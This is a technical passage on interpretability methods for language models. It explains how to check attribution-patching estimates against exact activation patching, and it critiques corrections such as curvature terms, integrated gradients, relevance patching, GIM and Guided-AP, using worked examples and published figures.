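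In the first row, only the second name differs between the prompts, so patching that position has the same effect as patching the whole layer. The exact effect is 6, and the score of 1.3 is less than a quarter of that. The last row also tests a single score directly, because after the last block only the last position can affect the answer.

Comparing neighbouring layers shows where the error arises. Let δ be the whole-layer patch before a block, δ′ the whole-layer patch after it, and g′ the slopes after it. Let J be the block's derivative in the base run, the matrix that turns a small change in its input into a change in its output. By the chain rule, the sum before the block is g′ · Jδ, while the sum after it is g′ · δ′. The difference,

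g′ · (δ′ − Jδ),

is the error from treating that one block as linear, converted into units of the metric by the base-run slopes. In the table, blocks 5 to 8 account for 3.3 of the 4.7 missing from the first row. Blocks 9 to 12 account for 0.8, the first four blocks for 0.3 and the final LayerNorm for 0.3.

The same sum can help a researcher choose between frozen and differentiated normalisation. A second backward pass with the divisors frozen gives a second set of sums, and the better setting for each layer is probably the one whose sum is closer to the known effect. The sum can also help check the first MLP's score, because in GPT-2 the sum after the first block splits into parts for the embedding, the first attention layer and the first MLP. If that sum is badly wrong and most of it comes from the MLP, the MLP's score is suspect.

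The sum can be correct even when the individual scores are wrong, because their errors can cancel. Suppose the exact effects at some layer are 2.5 for the second name and 3.5 for the last position, and the estimates are 4.5 and 1.5. Both estimates are off by 2, but they add up to the correct total of 6. Correct scores can also fail the check. If the model needs the changes at two positions together, patching either one alone does nothing, so scores of zero are correct for both even though patching both has an effect of 6. The check does not cover heads, because replacing all the heads in one layer leaves base-run values in the rest of the stream. The sums are best computed separately for each pair of prompts, since errors can also cancel in an average.

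### Norm and cosine

The researcher can also use the saved activations to compute the length of each patch relative to the residual stream, and the cosine between the base and source streams. For a head or neuron, the researcher first has to multiply the patch by the component's output weights, so that both lengths are measured in the same space. A long patch or a low cosine is a warning that the score may be wrong, but doesn't prove it.

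Patch lengths are more useful for comparing source prompts on the same model. Zhang and Wang repeated their tests with replacement activations taken from a prompt with a random token, taken from an unrelated prompt, or set to zero. In Pythia-1B, the median errors were 42.6%, 12.8% and 13.8%, respectively. They attribute the 42.6% to unusually long patches, although that run had only 320 measurements. In Gemma-2-2B, the errors were 7.4%, 16.1% and 18.3%, so the random token gave the smallest error there instead of the largest. A low error with one kind of source prompt does not carry over to another, so the patches are worth measuring again whenever the source changes.

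A saturated attention weight would not show up in either number. The length ratio does not apply to queries and keys because they are not part of the residual stream, and a modest change in one query can still move an attention weight from 0.01 to 0.95.

### Exchanging the two runs

One more backward pass, on the source run, gives the estimates for patching in the opposite direction. For a whole-layer patch, switching direction changes only the sign of the exact effect, so the two estimates should also be equal and opposite.

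If the metric has no terms above second order, half the gap between the two estimates is the curvature term. In the three-number example, the estimates are 3.5 and −4.5. Reversing the sign of the second gives 4.5, so half the gap is 0.5, which is exactly the error. In a real model, half the gap is only a rough guide to the size of the error, but computing it takes a single backward pass for all layers.

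For a single head or position, the comparison is harder to interpret because the exact effects may also differ between the two directions. A large disagreement between the estimates is a reason to patch the site exactly, but it doesn't prove that either one is wrong.

Estimates from the two directions can agree and still be wrong. Suppose an attention weight goes from 0.01 in the base run to 0.99 in the source run. The attention score moves by 9.19, and the sigmoid has the same slope of 0.0099 at both ends. Both directions therefore give an estimated change of 0.091, which is nearly 11 times smaller than the true change of 0.98.

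Repeating the estimate with a different metric is a weaker check. For neuron inputs in the last layer of Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found errors of 33.3% with a single logit, 38.9% with a logit difference and 40.9% with a log-probability. Two metrics can therefore give similar scores that are both wrong, because they share most of the error.

### Scaling the patch from 0 to 1

To see how the metric changes along the patch, a researcher can add *t*δ to the base activation at steps such as *t* = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 and plot the metric against *t*. This takes about ten forward passes per site, so it suits a few important or doubtful sites. The point at *t* = 1 is enough to give the exact effect, but the earlier points help show why an estimate failed.

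A straight line means the estimate is accurate. If the curve levels off, as it did for the edges that Syed and colleagues plotted, the estimate is too high, and if it steepens, the estimate is too low. A curve that rises and then falls back can produce a large score for a site with almost no effect.

A very small step is also a good test of the code. With *t* = 0.01, the change in the metric multiplied by 100 should be close to the estimated effect, whatever the shape of the rest of the curve. If it isn't, the researcher may have taken the gradient at the wrong site or subtracted the activations in the wrong order. The mismatch can also be harmless. Frozen normalisation deliberately makes the gradient differ from the model's true slope, so the two numbers need not agree. Rounding can also hide the effect of a small step, because the values that the 16-bit format bfloat16 can store near 3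 are about 0.016 apart. Running the test in 32-bit precision avoids this problem.

The plot covers one site on one pair of prompts. The activations between the two ends may also be ones that no prompt produces, so a bump in the middle explains a bad estimate but is not evidence of how the model treats real text.

### The reliability score

The reliability score measures curvature at the base activation without moving along the patch. It is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the estimated effect:

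R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|).

In the three-number example, the curvature term is 0.5 and the estimated effect is 3.5, so R is 0.14. The actual error is also 14% of the estimate, because that metric has no higher-order terms.

For one position of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, H has 768 × 768, or about 590,000, entries. But R only needs the vector H*δ*, called a Hessian-vector product, and a second backward pass can compute it without building H. The first pass computes the slopes and keeps the computation graph. The code then takes the dot product of the slopes with δ, which is the estimated effect, and differentiates that number with respect to the activation:

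```python
slope, = torch.autograd.grad(metric, act, create_graph=True)
estimate = (slope * delta).sum()
h_delta, = torch.autograd.grad(estimate, act)
curvature = 0.5 * (h_delta * delta).sum()
reliability = (curvature / estimate).abs()
```

The sign of the curvature term is also worth keeping. If it matches the sign of the estimated effect, the estimate is probably too small in magnitude, and if the signs differ, it is probably too large.

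### One site or all sites at once

Zhang and Wang report that this took 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components of Pythia-410M, compared with 0.8 seconds for plain attribution patching. They get every component's score from one product by putting all the patches into δ together and reading off each component's share. However, that share also includes the component's interactions with all the others, which are absent when a researcher patches that component alone.

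The three-number example shows the problem when each number is treated as a separate site. The metric 2*a*₁ − *a*₂ + *a*₁*a*₃ is linear in each number when the other two are fixed, so all three estimates are exact and every R should be zero. But the joint product splits the curvature term of 0.5 equally between the first and third numbers. The third has an estimated effect of 0.5, so its R is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, which makes an exact estimate look unreliable.

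Computing a separate product for every site avoids this, but each product takes at least one more backward pass, while a single forward pass would give the site's exact effect. The researcher can instead multiply each site's patch by +1 or −1 at random, compute one joint product, multiply each site's share by its own sign, and average over several rounds. A site's own curvature is multiplied by its sign squared, which is always 1, so it stays the same in every round, while its interactions with other sites change sign and average out. Zhang and colleagues use randomised estimates of this kind in one variant of their method.

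It is unclear which version produced the accuracy figures below, because Zhang and Wang count the computation per head in one place and for all components together in another.

### Error bound

The error in an estimate is the curvature term plus the higher-order remainder. Zhang and Wang define α as the largest possible remainder divided by the curvature term,

α = L₃‖δ‖³ / (3 |δᵀHδ|),

and prove that when α is below 1, the error as a fraction of the estimated effect lies between (1 − α)R and (1 + α)R. With R = 0.3 and α = 0.2, for example, the error is between 24% and 36% of the estimate. But L₃ is unknown in practice, so R comes without a guarantee. It is probably least dependable in the first layer, where the curvature changed fastest in GPT-2 Small.

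The bound also measures the error relative to the estimated effect. If the exact effect is 1 and the estimate is 0.2, the error is 400% of the estimate but 80% of the exact effect. A badly underestimated site can therefore be expected to have an R above 1.

R can be zero even when a score is bad. In the earlier example, where an attention weight falls from 0.5 to 0.018, the estimate is about twice the true fall. But the sigmoid has no curvature at its midpoint, so the curvature term and R are both zero. α was meant to cover this case, since it grows without limit as the curvature term shrinks to zero.

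### How well the score detects bad estimates

Zhang and Wang tested R on 3,600 measurements of attention heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M and found a rank correlation of 0.48 between R and the true relative error. R's AUC for detecting estimates with errors above 50% was 0.70, so a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher R than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time (chance would be 50%).

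They recommend treating a component as suspect if R is above 0.3. In this test, that threshold flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. This makes it good enough for choosing which sites to patch exactly, but not for discarding scores.

These figures are hard to reconcile. They imply that about 16% of the estimates were bad and that the threshold flagged 31% of the good ones along with 89% of the bad ones. Those rates would give an AUC of 0.79 even if R were no better than chance at ordering components on the same side of the threshold. For the AUC to fall to 0.70, R would usually have to be higher for good estimates than for bad ones among the flagged components. Either the figures come from different samples, or a very high R is no stronger a sign of a bad estimate than a moderately high one.

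The share of flagged components also varies. In a separate analysis, the same threshold flagged 7.0% of components in Pythia-410M, 14.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19.0% in Gemma-2-2B. A different mix of components may explain the drop from 40% to 7%, since neuron inputs have much larger errors than heads, but the second analysis's mix is not reported.

Zhang and Wang claim much better results for most components. They sorted the components into four equal groups by the length of the patch, and separately by the size of the exact effect. In each of the top three groups, the AUC was above 0.97 in every model. They do not explain in their appendices why the overall AUC for Pythia-410M is so much lower.

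The AUC is probably lower across all four groups (0.70) than in the top three (0.97) because most of the bad estimates are in the lowest group. If all four groups had the same share of bad estimates, 56% of the comparisons between a good and a bad estimate would involve only the top three groups. The remaining comparisons would then have to average 0.35, well below chance, to bring the total down to 0.70. Exact effects in the lowest group are close to zero, so a tiny absolute error there is a large relative one. For example, an estimate of 0.0002 for an exact effect of 0.0001 counts as 100% wrong, even though the difference is too small to matter.

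If this is right, R works considerably better on the sites that matter than an AUC of 0.70 suggests. Researchers don't know the exact effects in advance, but they can sort sites by patch length or ignore those where both the estimate and the curvature term are negligible. Zhang and Wang likewise recommend looking at the absolute error when the estimated effect is close to zero. None of these tests covers whole residual streams. Adding the curvature term removes most of the typical error there, so R should be informative, but nobody has measured how often it detects bad residual-stream scores.

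### The head that a top-20 list misses

L4H11, the false negative in GPT-2 Small, shows what R can add. Its estimated effect is 0.174 and its curvature term is 0.230, so

R = 0.230 / 0.174 = 1.32,

more than four times the threshold of 0.3. The curvature term is also positive, like the estimate, which correctly suggests that the estimate is too small. A researcher who patches the top 20 heads would find L4H11 by also patching any flagged head with a sizeable curvature term.

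R detects the error but underestimates its size. The exact effect is 0.765, so the true error is 0.591, which is 340% of the estimate rather than the 132% given by R. The higher-order remainder of 0.361 is larger than the curvature term, so α must be above 1 and the two-sided bound doesn't apply. Adding the curvature term moves the head from 27th place to 12th, which is high enough for it to be tested but still five places too low.

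### Patching a random sample exactly

Every check so far except the full-length patch relies on indirect evidence. Exact patching directly measures the effect that a score estimates, and at the sites where attribution patching is least reliable, it often takes few enough forward passes to cover every position. On a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 Small, patching the residual stream before each block at every position takes 180 forward passes, and patching the first MLP at every position takes 15. Positions before the first changed token can be skipped.

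For heads and neurons in larger models, you can't learn much about the other scores by testing only the highest estimates. Zhang and colleagues point out that a large effect does not imply a large error. When they need a representative sample, they sort the components by the absolute size of the estimated effect, divide the list into equal groups and draw the same number at random from each. Their method, Guided-AP, then uses the errors in the sample to correct the other scores, but the sample is also useful as a check without that correction.

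The errors should keep their signs, because a median error well away from zero means that most of a group's scores are off in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues found this to be common on a single prompt. Finding a few large exact effects among the lowest-ranked groups is worse, because it means that important sites are ranked too low.

A small sample can estimate the typical error but can't rule out rare large ones. Suppose a researcher divides 10,000 sites into five groups of 2,000 and patches 20 from each. If none of the 20 sites in the lowest-scoring group has a large effect, then at 95% confidence up to 14% of that group, or about 280 sites, could still have one. Getting that limit below 1% takes about 300 patches in that group alone. A small sample can also miss errors concentrated in a few places. If four of 144 heads carry most of the error, a random sample of 20 heads has a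 55% chance of including none of them.

### Bounding the effects that were missed

Kramár and colleagues designed a diagnostic for this remaining risk. It patches many low-scoring sites at once and works out from the results how large any single missed effect could be. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside the sites with the highest estimated effects (1,024 in their main example), which the researcher can patch one by one.
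2. Include each remaining site in a random subset with a small probability *p*, such as 0.01 or 0.03. Patch the whole subset in one forward pass and record the effect.
3. Repeat this with many new subsets.
4. For each site, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it.

If effects add up, the other sites in the subsets contribute equally to both averages, apart from chance. The difference between the averages is then an unbiased estimate of the site's own effect. Each forward pass provides evidence about every site.

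The next step is a statistical test. The hypothesis to reject is that the site's effect is at least θ in size. Let *m*₊, *s*₊ and *n*₊ be the mean, standard deviation and number of the subsets that contain the site, and *m*₋, *s*₋ and *n*₋ the same for those that don't. Welch's *t*-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, uses

*t* = (θ − |*m*₊ − *m*₋|) / √(*s*₊²/*n*₊ + *s*₋²/*n*₋).

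A large *t* gives a small p-value, which is evidence that the effect is below θ. Every site has to pass this test to rule out a large effect anywhere, so Kramár and colleagues take the largest p-value among the sites. The bound is the smallest θ at which that p-value is below the chosen limit, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence.

Suppose a million sites remain, with 10,000 subsets and *p* = 0.01 (again invented numbers). Each site appears in about 100 subsets. If the subset effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of each difference is about 0.05. If none of the million sites had any effect, the largest difference would still be about five standard errors, or 0.25, by chance. The test adds another 1.66 standard errors, which gives a bound of about 0.33. That would exclude an effect of 1 but not one of 0.3. Four times as many subsets would halve the bound. Testing each site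 individually would take a million passes instead of 10,000, but if only 10,000 sites remained, 10,000 passes would be enough to measure every effect exactly.

The diagnostic saves the most compute over a large set of prompts, because each subset can use a different prompt pair and the number of passes does not grow with the number of pairs. In tests on Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found that in a case with a large false negative, the bound approached the size of the largest one reasonably early. Over a distribution of prompts with no large false negative, the bound kept falling as they added subsets, and the diagnostic took much less compute than patching the top 1,024 sites on every pair. However, the bound over many prompts applies to a site's average signed effect, so it could still miss a site that strongly favours one answer on half the prompts and the other answer on the rest.

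The paper's pseudocode for the test leaves out a factor of *n* when computing the variance, which makes the bound looser than necessary. The correct variance is the sum of the squared effects minus *n* times the squared mean, all divided by *n* − 1. The appendix also describes a search for the largest suitable θ, while the main text correctly uses the smallest.

The test assumes that the subset effects are roughly normally distributed, without skew. Kramár and colleagues report that this tended to hold when they checked, and suggest bootstrapping (recomputing the result on random resamples of the data) as a safer alternative that takes more compute.

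Additivity is the more serious assumption. The paper uses a simple model of pairwise interactions to show that the estimate for a site is off by *p* times the sum of its interactions with all the other sites. If that sum is 2, the bias is 0.02 when *p* is 0.01 and 0.06 when *p* is 0.03. A smaller *p* reduces the bias, but it also puts each site in fewer subsets, which increases the standard error.

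The diagnostic is unsuitable for residual streams because they badly violate additivity. If a subset includes the streams before blocks 5 and 9 at the same position, the second replacement overwrites whatever the first contributed there. The diagnostic should therefore be limited to small sites such as heads and neurons.

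## Correcting or replacing scores that fail

### Patching the worst sites exactly

The simplest remedy for a score that fails a check is to replace it with the exact effect. This is usually feasible for the sites that attribution patching estimates least accurately, because there are few of them. At each token position, a model has one residual-stream site per block and one first MLP, compared with thousands of neurons in every layer.

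| Model and prompt | Residual streams | First MLP outputs | Attention heads | MLP neurons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 Small, 15 tokens | 180 | 15 | 2,160 | 552,960 |
| GPT-2 Small, 1,000 tokens | 12,000 | 1,000 | 144,000 | 36.9 million |
| Gemma-2-9B, 15 tokens | 630 | 15 | 10,080 | 9.0 million |
| Gemma-2-9B, 1,000 tokens | 42,000 | 1,000 | 672,000 | 602 million |

Each site needs one forward pass. The number of residual stream sites is proportional to both the number of layers and the length of the prompt, and increasing either also increases the compute per pass. Doubling the prompt length doubles the number of sites and at least doubles the compute per pass, so the total compute at least quadruples. Doubling the number of layers has the same effect.

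Zhang and colleagues took 125 seconds to patch all 14,336 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B on an IOI prompt, or about 9 milliseconds per patch. If patching a residual stream takes as long as patching a neuron, all 630 streams on a 15-token prompt would take about 6 seconds, and 100 such prompt pairs would take under 10 minutes. Patching every neuron would take almost a day for one pair and three months for 100. Because total time grows quadratically with prompt length, patching the streams for a single 1,000-token pair would take about 7 hours at the same rate, and patching the first MLP would take about 10 minutes. These are rough figures for one GPU, but they suggest that exact patching of whole streams is practical for typical circuit experiments and becomes impractical at around a thousand tokens, or earlier with many prompts.

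Researchers can extend this limit by starting each patched run at the patched block from saved activations, which saves about half the compute on average. On a long prompt, they can also patch spans of tokens together and split only the spans that have an effect, although this misses any span in which two effects cancel.

### Averaging the gradient along the patch

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the base activation with an average of the slopes along the patch. The method rests on an exact identity:

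M(*a* + δ) − M(*a*) = ∫₀¹ δ · ∇M(*a* + *t*δ) d*t*.

In practice, the researcher computes the gradient at a few values of *t* and averages the results. For the attention weight that rises from 0.01 to 0.95, the gradient at the base predicts a rise of only 0.075. Averaging the gradients at *t* = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 predicts a rise of 0.90, close to the true 0.94, because three of the five points lie on the steep part of the sigmoid.

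For a single site, integrated gradients takes more compute than measuring the exact effect. With ten points, it needs ten forward and ten backward passes, which take about as much compute as 30 forward passes, whereas activation patching needs one forward pass. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten-point integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, and call the method infeasible at that size. At the same 30-to-1 ratio, patching those heads exactly would take less than one GPU-day. Computing integrated gradients one site at a time is therefore useful for studying the error in attribution patching, but not for saving compute over exact patching.

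EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) saves compute by shifting the activations at all sites at once. In the version that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes, the researcher mixes the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each mixture, averages the gradients at each component, and multiplies the patch by this average. With *m* mixtures, this takes *m* forward and *m* backward passes, regardless of the number of sites.

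The resulting scores have a different meaning, because every other component moves too. If the three numbers in the made-up metric 2*a*₁ − *a*₂ + *a*₁*a*₃ are separate sites, patching them one at a time has exact effects of 2, 1 and 0.5. When all three move together, the average slopes are 2.25, −1 and 1.5, which give scores of 2.25, 1 and 0.75. These add up to 4, the exact effect of patching everything, but the first and third are each 0.25 too high as estimates of patching one site, because the method splits the interaction between *a*₁ and *a*₃ equally between them.

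This difference disappears for the residual stream before the first block. If the prompts differ in one token, mixing the embeddings changes only that site at that depth, so the score approaches the exact effect as the number of mixtures grows. After the first block, the activations no longer move in a straight line between their base and source values, and even the sum over a whole layer can be wrong.

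### Adding curvature in one step or several

Zhang and Wang's main correction is to add the curvature term, ½δᵀHδ, to the estimated effect. For whole residual streams, this removed about two-thirds of the typical error. A single correction still relies on the curvature at the base activation, so they also tested a version that divides the patch into *K* equal steps. It computes both the slope and the curvature at the start of each step:

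estimate = Σₖ [∇M(*a*ₖ) · δ/*K* + δᵀH(*a*ₖ)δ / (2*K*²)],

where *a*ₖ = *a* + *k*δ/*K* and *k* runs from 0 to *K* − 1. The limit on the remaining error falls from L₃‖δ‖³/6 to L₃‖δ‖³/(6*K*²), so five steps reduce it by a factor of 25.

The table gives their errors on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
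|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |

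On IOI, five steps remove most of the error in Llama and GPT-2 Small, but in Pythia-410M a single step makes the error more than twice as large. Zhang and Wang attribute this increase to patches so long that the Taylor expansion no longer works. Adding a third-order term did not help either.

A correction can overshoot on a sigmoid. For the weight that rises from 0.01 to 0.95, the true rise is 0.94, but one step predicts 0.35 and two steps predict 1.49. The second step starts at a weight of 0.30, where the curve is steep and still getting steeper. The correction extends this steepening over half the patch, but the curve soon passes its midpoint and flattens out. Five steps are short enough to follow the bend, and predict 0.96. More steps eventually help, but two steps miss by almost as much as one, so a researcher should increase *K* until the result stops changing.

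The factual-recall rows are harder to explain. Integrated gradients and the multi-step correction should both approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. In the two smaller models, they agree to within half a percentage point but differ from the exact effects by 40% to 64%. On IOI in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients did slightly worse with 35 points than with ten (18.47% against 17.26%). Both methods could be missing the same narrow jump between their sampled points. The exact runs may also have patched something slightly different from what the gradients measured, or rounding may have affected one of them. Zhang and Wang don't discuss the discrepancy. If the measurements are mismatched, part of the large factual-recall error doesn't come from linear approximation, and attribution patching is more accurate on that task than it appears.

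### When a correction takes longer than an exact patch

Zhang and Wang recommend the one-step correction for large models because it can cover all components together with two backward passes. But a joint product also includes interactions between sites, and avoiding them takes at least two backward passes per site.

The runtimes reported for the one-step correction fit better with computing a separate Hessian-vector product for each head. The correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task on the large models. With 50 prompts and 1,024 heads, 2.4 hours is 0.17 seconds per head per prompt, close to the 0.13 seconds that Zhang and colleagues later measured for one Hessian-vector product on Qwen3-8B. They measured 0.009 seconds for an exact patch, about a fifteenth of the time. But they ran the exact patches in batches of 16 and the products one at a time, so better code might narrow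 the gap.

A direct comparison on Gemma-2-9B is even less favourable. On an IOI prompt, Zhang and colleagues took 132 seconds to apply the four-step correction to the 256 neurons with the largest estimates in a layer. Patching all 14,336 neurons exactly took 125 seconds and left no error. On factual recall, the correction took 132 seconds and exact patching took 53. Integrated gradients with eight points took about 147 seconds on both tasks. Two of the three researchers had developed the correction, so they had no obvious reason to bias the comparison against it.

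Flagging suspect sites first reduces the number of products. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang got 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute by correcting only the heads with a reliability score above 0.1. However, once a researcher has a short list of flagged sites, patching them exactly is faster and more accurate than correcting their scores. The curvature correction makes most sense when computed jointly for very many small sites, such as all the neurons in a model, if the interactions between sites are weak or the researcher uses random signs to average them out.

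### Relevance patching

*RelP* keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method for explaining predictions. LRP starts with the output and divides it among the components of each earlier layer, using rules meant to keep the total constant. In code, most of the rules just treat part of an operation as a constant during the backward pass, so the method still needs two forward passes and one backward pass. The rules for a transformer are:

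- For LayerNorm and RMSNorm, treat the divisor as a constant. This is frozen normalisation.
- For an activation function such as GELU, which multiplies its input *x* by a factor Φ(*x*) between 0 and 1, treat the factor as a constant. The coefficient is then Φ(*x*) instead of the true slope.
- For linear layers, use the ordinary gradient. LRP has other rules that suppress noise or favour positive contributions, but the experiments did not use them.
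- For a gated MLP, halve the gradient through the product of its two functions. Only Qwen2 and Gemma 2 needed this rule.
- For attention, treat the attention weights as constants. The experiments left this rule out, so gradients passed through attention as usual.

The GELU rule is exact when a patch sets the neuron's input to zero. Changing the input from 2 to zero lowers the output by 1.95. The rule's coefficient, Φ(2) = 0.977, correctly predicts this fall, while the true slope of 1.085 predicts 2.17. But patches rarely set activations to zero. If the input rises from −3 to 2, the output rises by 1.96, yet the rule predicts a rise of only 0.007 because Φ(−3) is almost zero. A neuron that is off in the base run can still be a false negative.

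Halving has the same limitation. It gives the right answer when the input is removed altogether, but only about half the right answer for a small change. Edin and colleagues, who also use halving, give an example in which a query is 4 times an input *X* and a key is 5 times the same input, so their product is 20*X*². When *X* falls from 3 to 0, the product falls by 180. The ordinary gradient predicts 360, and halving reduces that to the correct 180. When *X* falls only from 3 to 2.9, the product falls by 11.8. The ordinary gradient predicts 12, and halving predicts 6.

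Despite these limits, the published results for large sites are the best of any fast method. *RelP* compares scores from both relevance patching and attribution patching with exact effects on 100 IOI prompt pairs. The figures are Pearson correlations, where 1 means that the scores and the exact effects fall on a rising straight line.

| Model | Residual stream, attribution patching | Residual stream, relevance patching | MLP outputs, attribution patching | MLP outputs, relevance patching |
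|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.671 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.728 | 0.898 | 0.507 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.695 | 0.874 | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.684 | 0.922 | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.910 | 0.952 |

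Relevance patching does better in all 16 comparisons. For attention outputs, where attribution patching was already good in most models, relevance patching does better in seven of the eight but slightly worse in GPT-2 Small (0.962 against 0.979).

In GPT-2 and Pythia, the only differences from attribution patching are the frozen divisor and the GELU rule, so one or both must account for the improvement. *RelP* does not test them separately. A researcher could do this by first freezing the divisor, then adding the GELU rule, and comparing each version with the exact effects.

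Scores can correlate highly with the exact effects and still have the wrong size. If every score were half the exact effect, the correlation would still be 1. Both the GELU rule and the halving change the size of the scores. A few very large effects can also dominate a correlation. The results support using relevance patching to rank residual streams and MLP outputs, but measuring how much one site contributes still requires an exact patch. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, the correlation for residual streams is only 0.549, which is too low even for ranking with much confidence.

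*RelP* also tested the method on autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, using subject-verb agreement. The circuits it found preserved the model's behaviour about as well as those found with ten-point integrated gradients. But the test left out the first third of each circuit, so it provides no evidence about early layers.

### GIM and attention scores that compensate for each other

Edin and colleagues designed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) for cases in which several components do the same job. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.5 on each of two tokens with a value of 1, and almost no weight on a third token with a value of 0. Lowering the attention score of one of the first two tokens moves its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. Lowering both scores moves weight to the third token, and the output falls. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair.

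The gradient is close to zero here even though neither attention weight is saturated. Let *s*ⱼ be the weight on token *j*, and *g*ⱼ the slope of the output with respect to that weight. The slope with respect to the token's attention score is

*s*ⱼ × Σₖ *s*ₖ(*g*ⱼ − *g*ₖ).

Tokens that supply the same information have the same *g*, so their terms cancel. With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the slope for the first token is 0.495 × 0.01 × 1, or about 0.005.

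GIM makes three changes to the backward pass. The first recomputes the attention weights at a higher temperature, which makes them more equal. Edin and colleagues chose a temperature of 2, which changes the weights in the example to 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066 and raises the sum above to 0.031. The second change freezes the normalisation. The third halves the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. This happens between queries and keys, between attention weights and values, and inside gated MLPs. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is too coarse when a component affects one of the two quantities much more than the other.

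GIM's first change is meant to approximate the effect of changing both attention scores together, rather than the exact effect of patching one. Patching only one would hardly change the output, so the ordinary gradient's near-zero estimate is correct for that patch. Edin and colleagues say that the right choice depends on whether the change under study would affect both scores, and that GIM assumes it always would. This assumption is more plausible for a change early in the model, which can affect many attention scores at once, than for a patch to one key.

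### Circuit faithfulness or accuracy at each site

Edin and colleagues tested the circuits GIM finds on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which keeps a model's highest-scoring edges, replaces all the others with their values from a second prompt, and measures how much of the model's performance survives. CPR is the area under the curve of surviving performance against circuit size. It can exceed 1 because the selection favours edges that help the right answer and drops those that oppose it. Averaged over 11 combinations of model and task, GIM scored 2.13, EAP-IG 1.56 and edge attribution patching 0.93. GIM was only about level with EAP-IG on a second measure, in which edges are ranked by the absolute size of their scores and the circuit is judged by how closely it matches the whole model.

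Zhang and Wang instead compared GIM's scores for individual heads with their exact effects. On the five most important heads, GIM had a larger error than attribution patching in 12 of 13 tests. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, for example, the error was 18% for attribution patching and 55% for GIM. Halving the gradient could cause such errors by shrinking every score, but GIM also ranked the heads less accurately. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching found 46% of the true top five heads on average, and GIM found 24%.

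In a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M, however, GIM reduced the median head error from 4.4% to 2.6%. So it may improve the scores of typical heads but worsen those of important heads. Zhang and Wang say only that their version changes the gradient through the attention weights, so it is unclear whether they included the other two changes.

The benchmark results show that the two tests measure different things. Scoring edges by exact patching has no approximation error, yet its circuits did worse than GIM's in two of the three cases where both have results. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, exact patching scored 1.21 to GIM's 2.02 on IOI, and 0.85 to GIM's 2.47 on multiple-choice questions. In GPT-2 Small, exact patching was slightly ahead on IOI, at 2.30 to 2.24. A circuit is a large group of edges, and the exact effect of a single edge doesn't capture how edges interact.

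*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG, found that exact patching produced more faithful circuits on IOI. These circuits quickly passed 0.8 in faithfulness to the original model, while those from edge attribution patching and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6. Exact patching had no clear advantage on Greater-Than or a task about capital cities. The ranking of methods by circuit quality therefore depends on the task and the measure.

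The right way to check a particular site's score is to compare it with the result of exact patching, because the score is meant to estimate what happens when that site changes. Circuit faithfulness is the right test when the goal is to find a small part of the model that reproduces a behaviour. A high GIM score can be a good reason to include an edge in a circuit, but a researcher shouldn't report it as an estimate of the edge's exact effect.

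### One correction from a small exact sample

Guided-AP, from Zhang and colleagues, uses exact patches to correct the scores of sites that it never patches. It relies on the tendency of errors on the same prompt to share a sign. On a single prompt, it works as follows:

1. Draw the sample described earlier from a layer's neurons, eight from each of eight groups ranked by estimated effect, and patch these 64 exactly.
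2. Subtract each of these neurons' estimated effect from its exact effect, and take the median of the 64 differences.
3. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest estimates among the rest exactly.
4. Keep the exact effects of all 256 patched neurons, and add the median to the estimates of all the others.

The comparison method uses the same runtime to patch the neurons with the largest estimates and leaves the other estimates unchanged. On three layers of Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP's average error was lower than that method's by 17% on IOI, 26% on factual recall and 20% on subject-verb agreement. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, its average error was 11% to 24% lower.

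The random sample matters because the neurons with the largest estimates are not typical. When Zhang and colleagues instead computed the median error from those neurons and added it to the other estimates, the results got worse in eight of nine settings, and the error on IOI in Gemma nearly doubled. The median also worked better than the mean, which a few large errors can distort.

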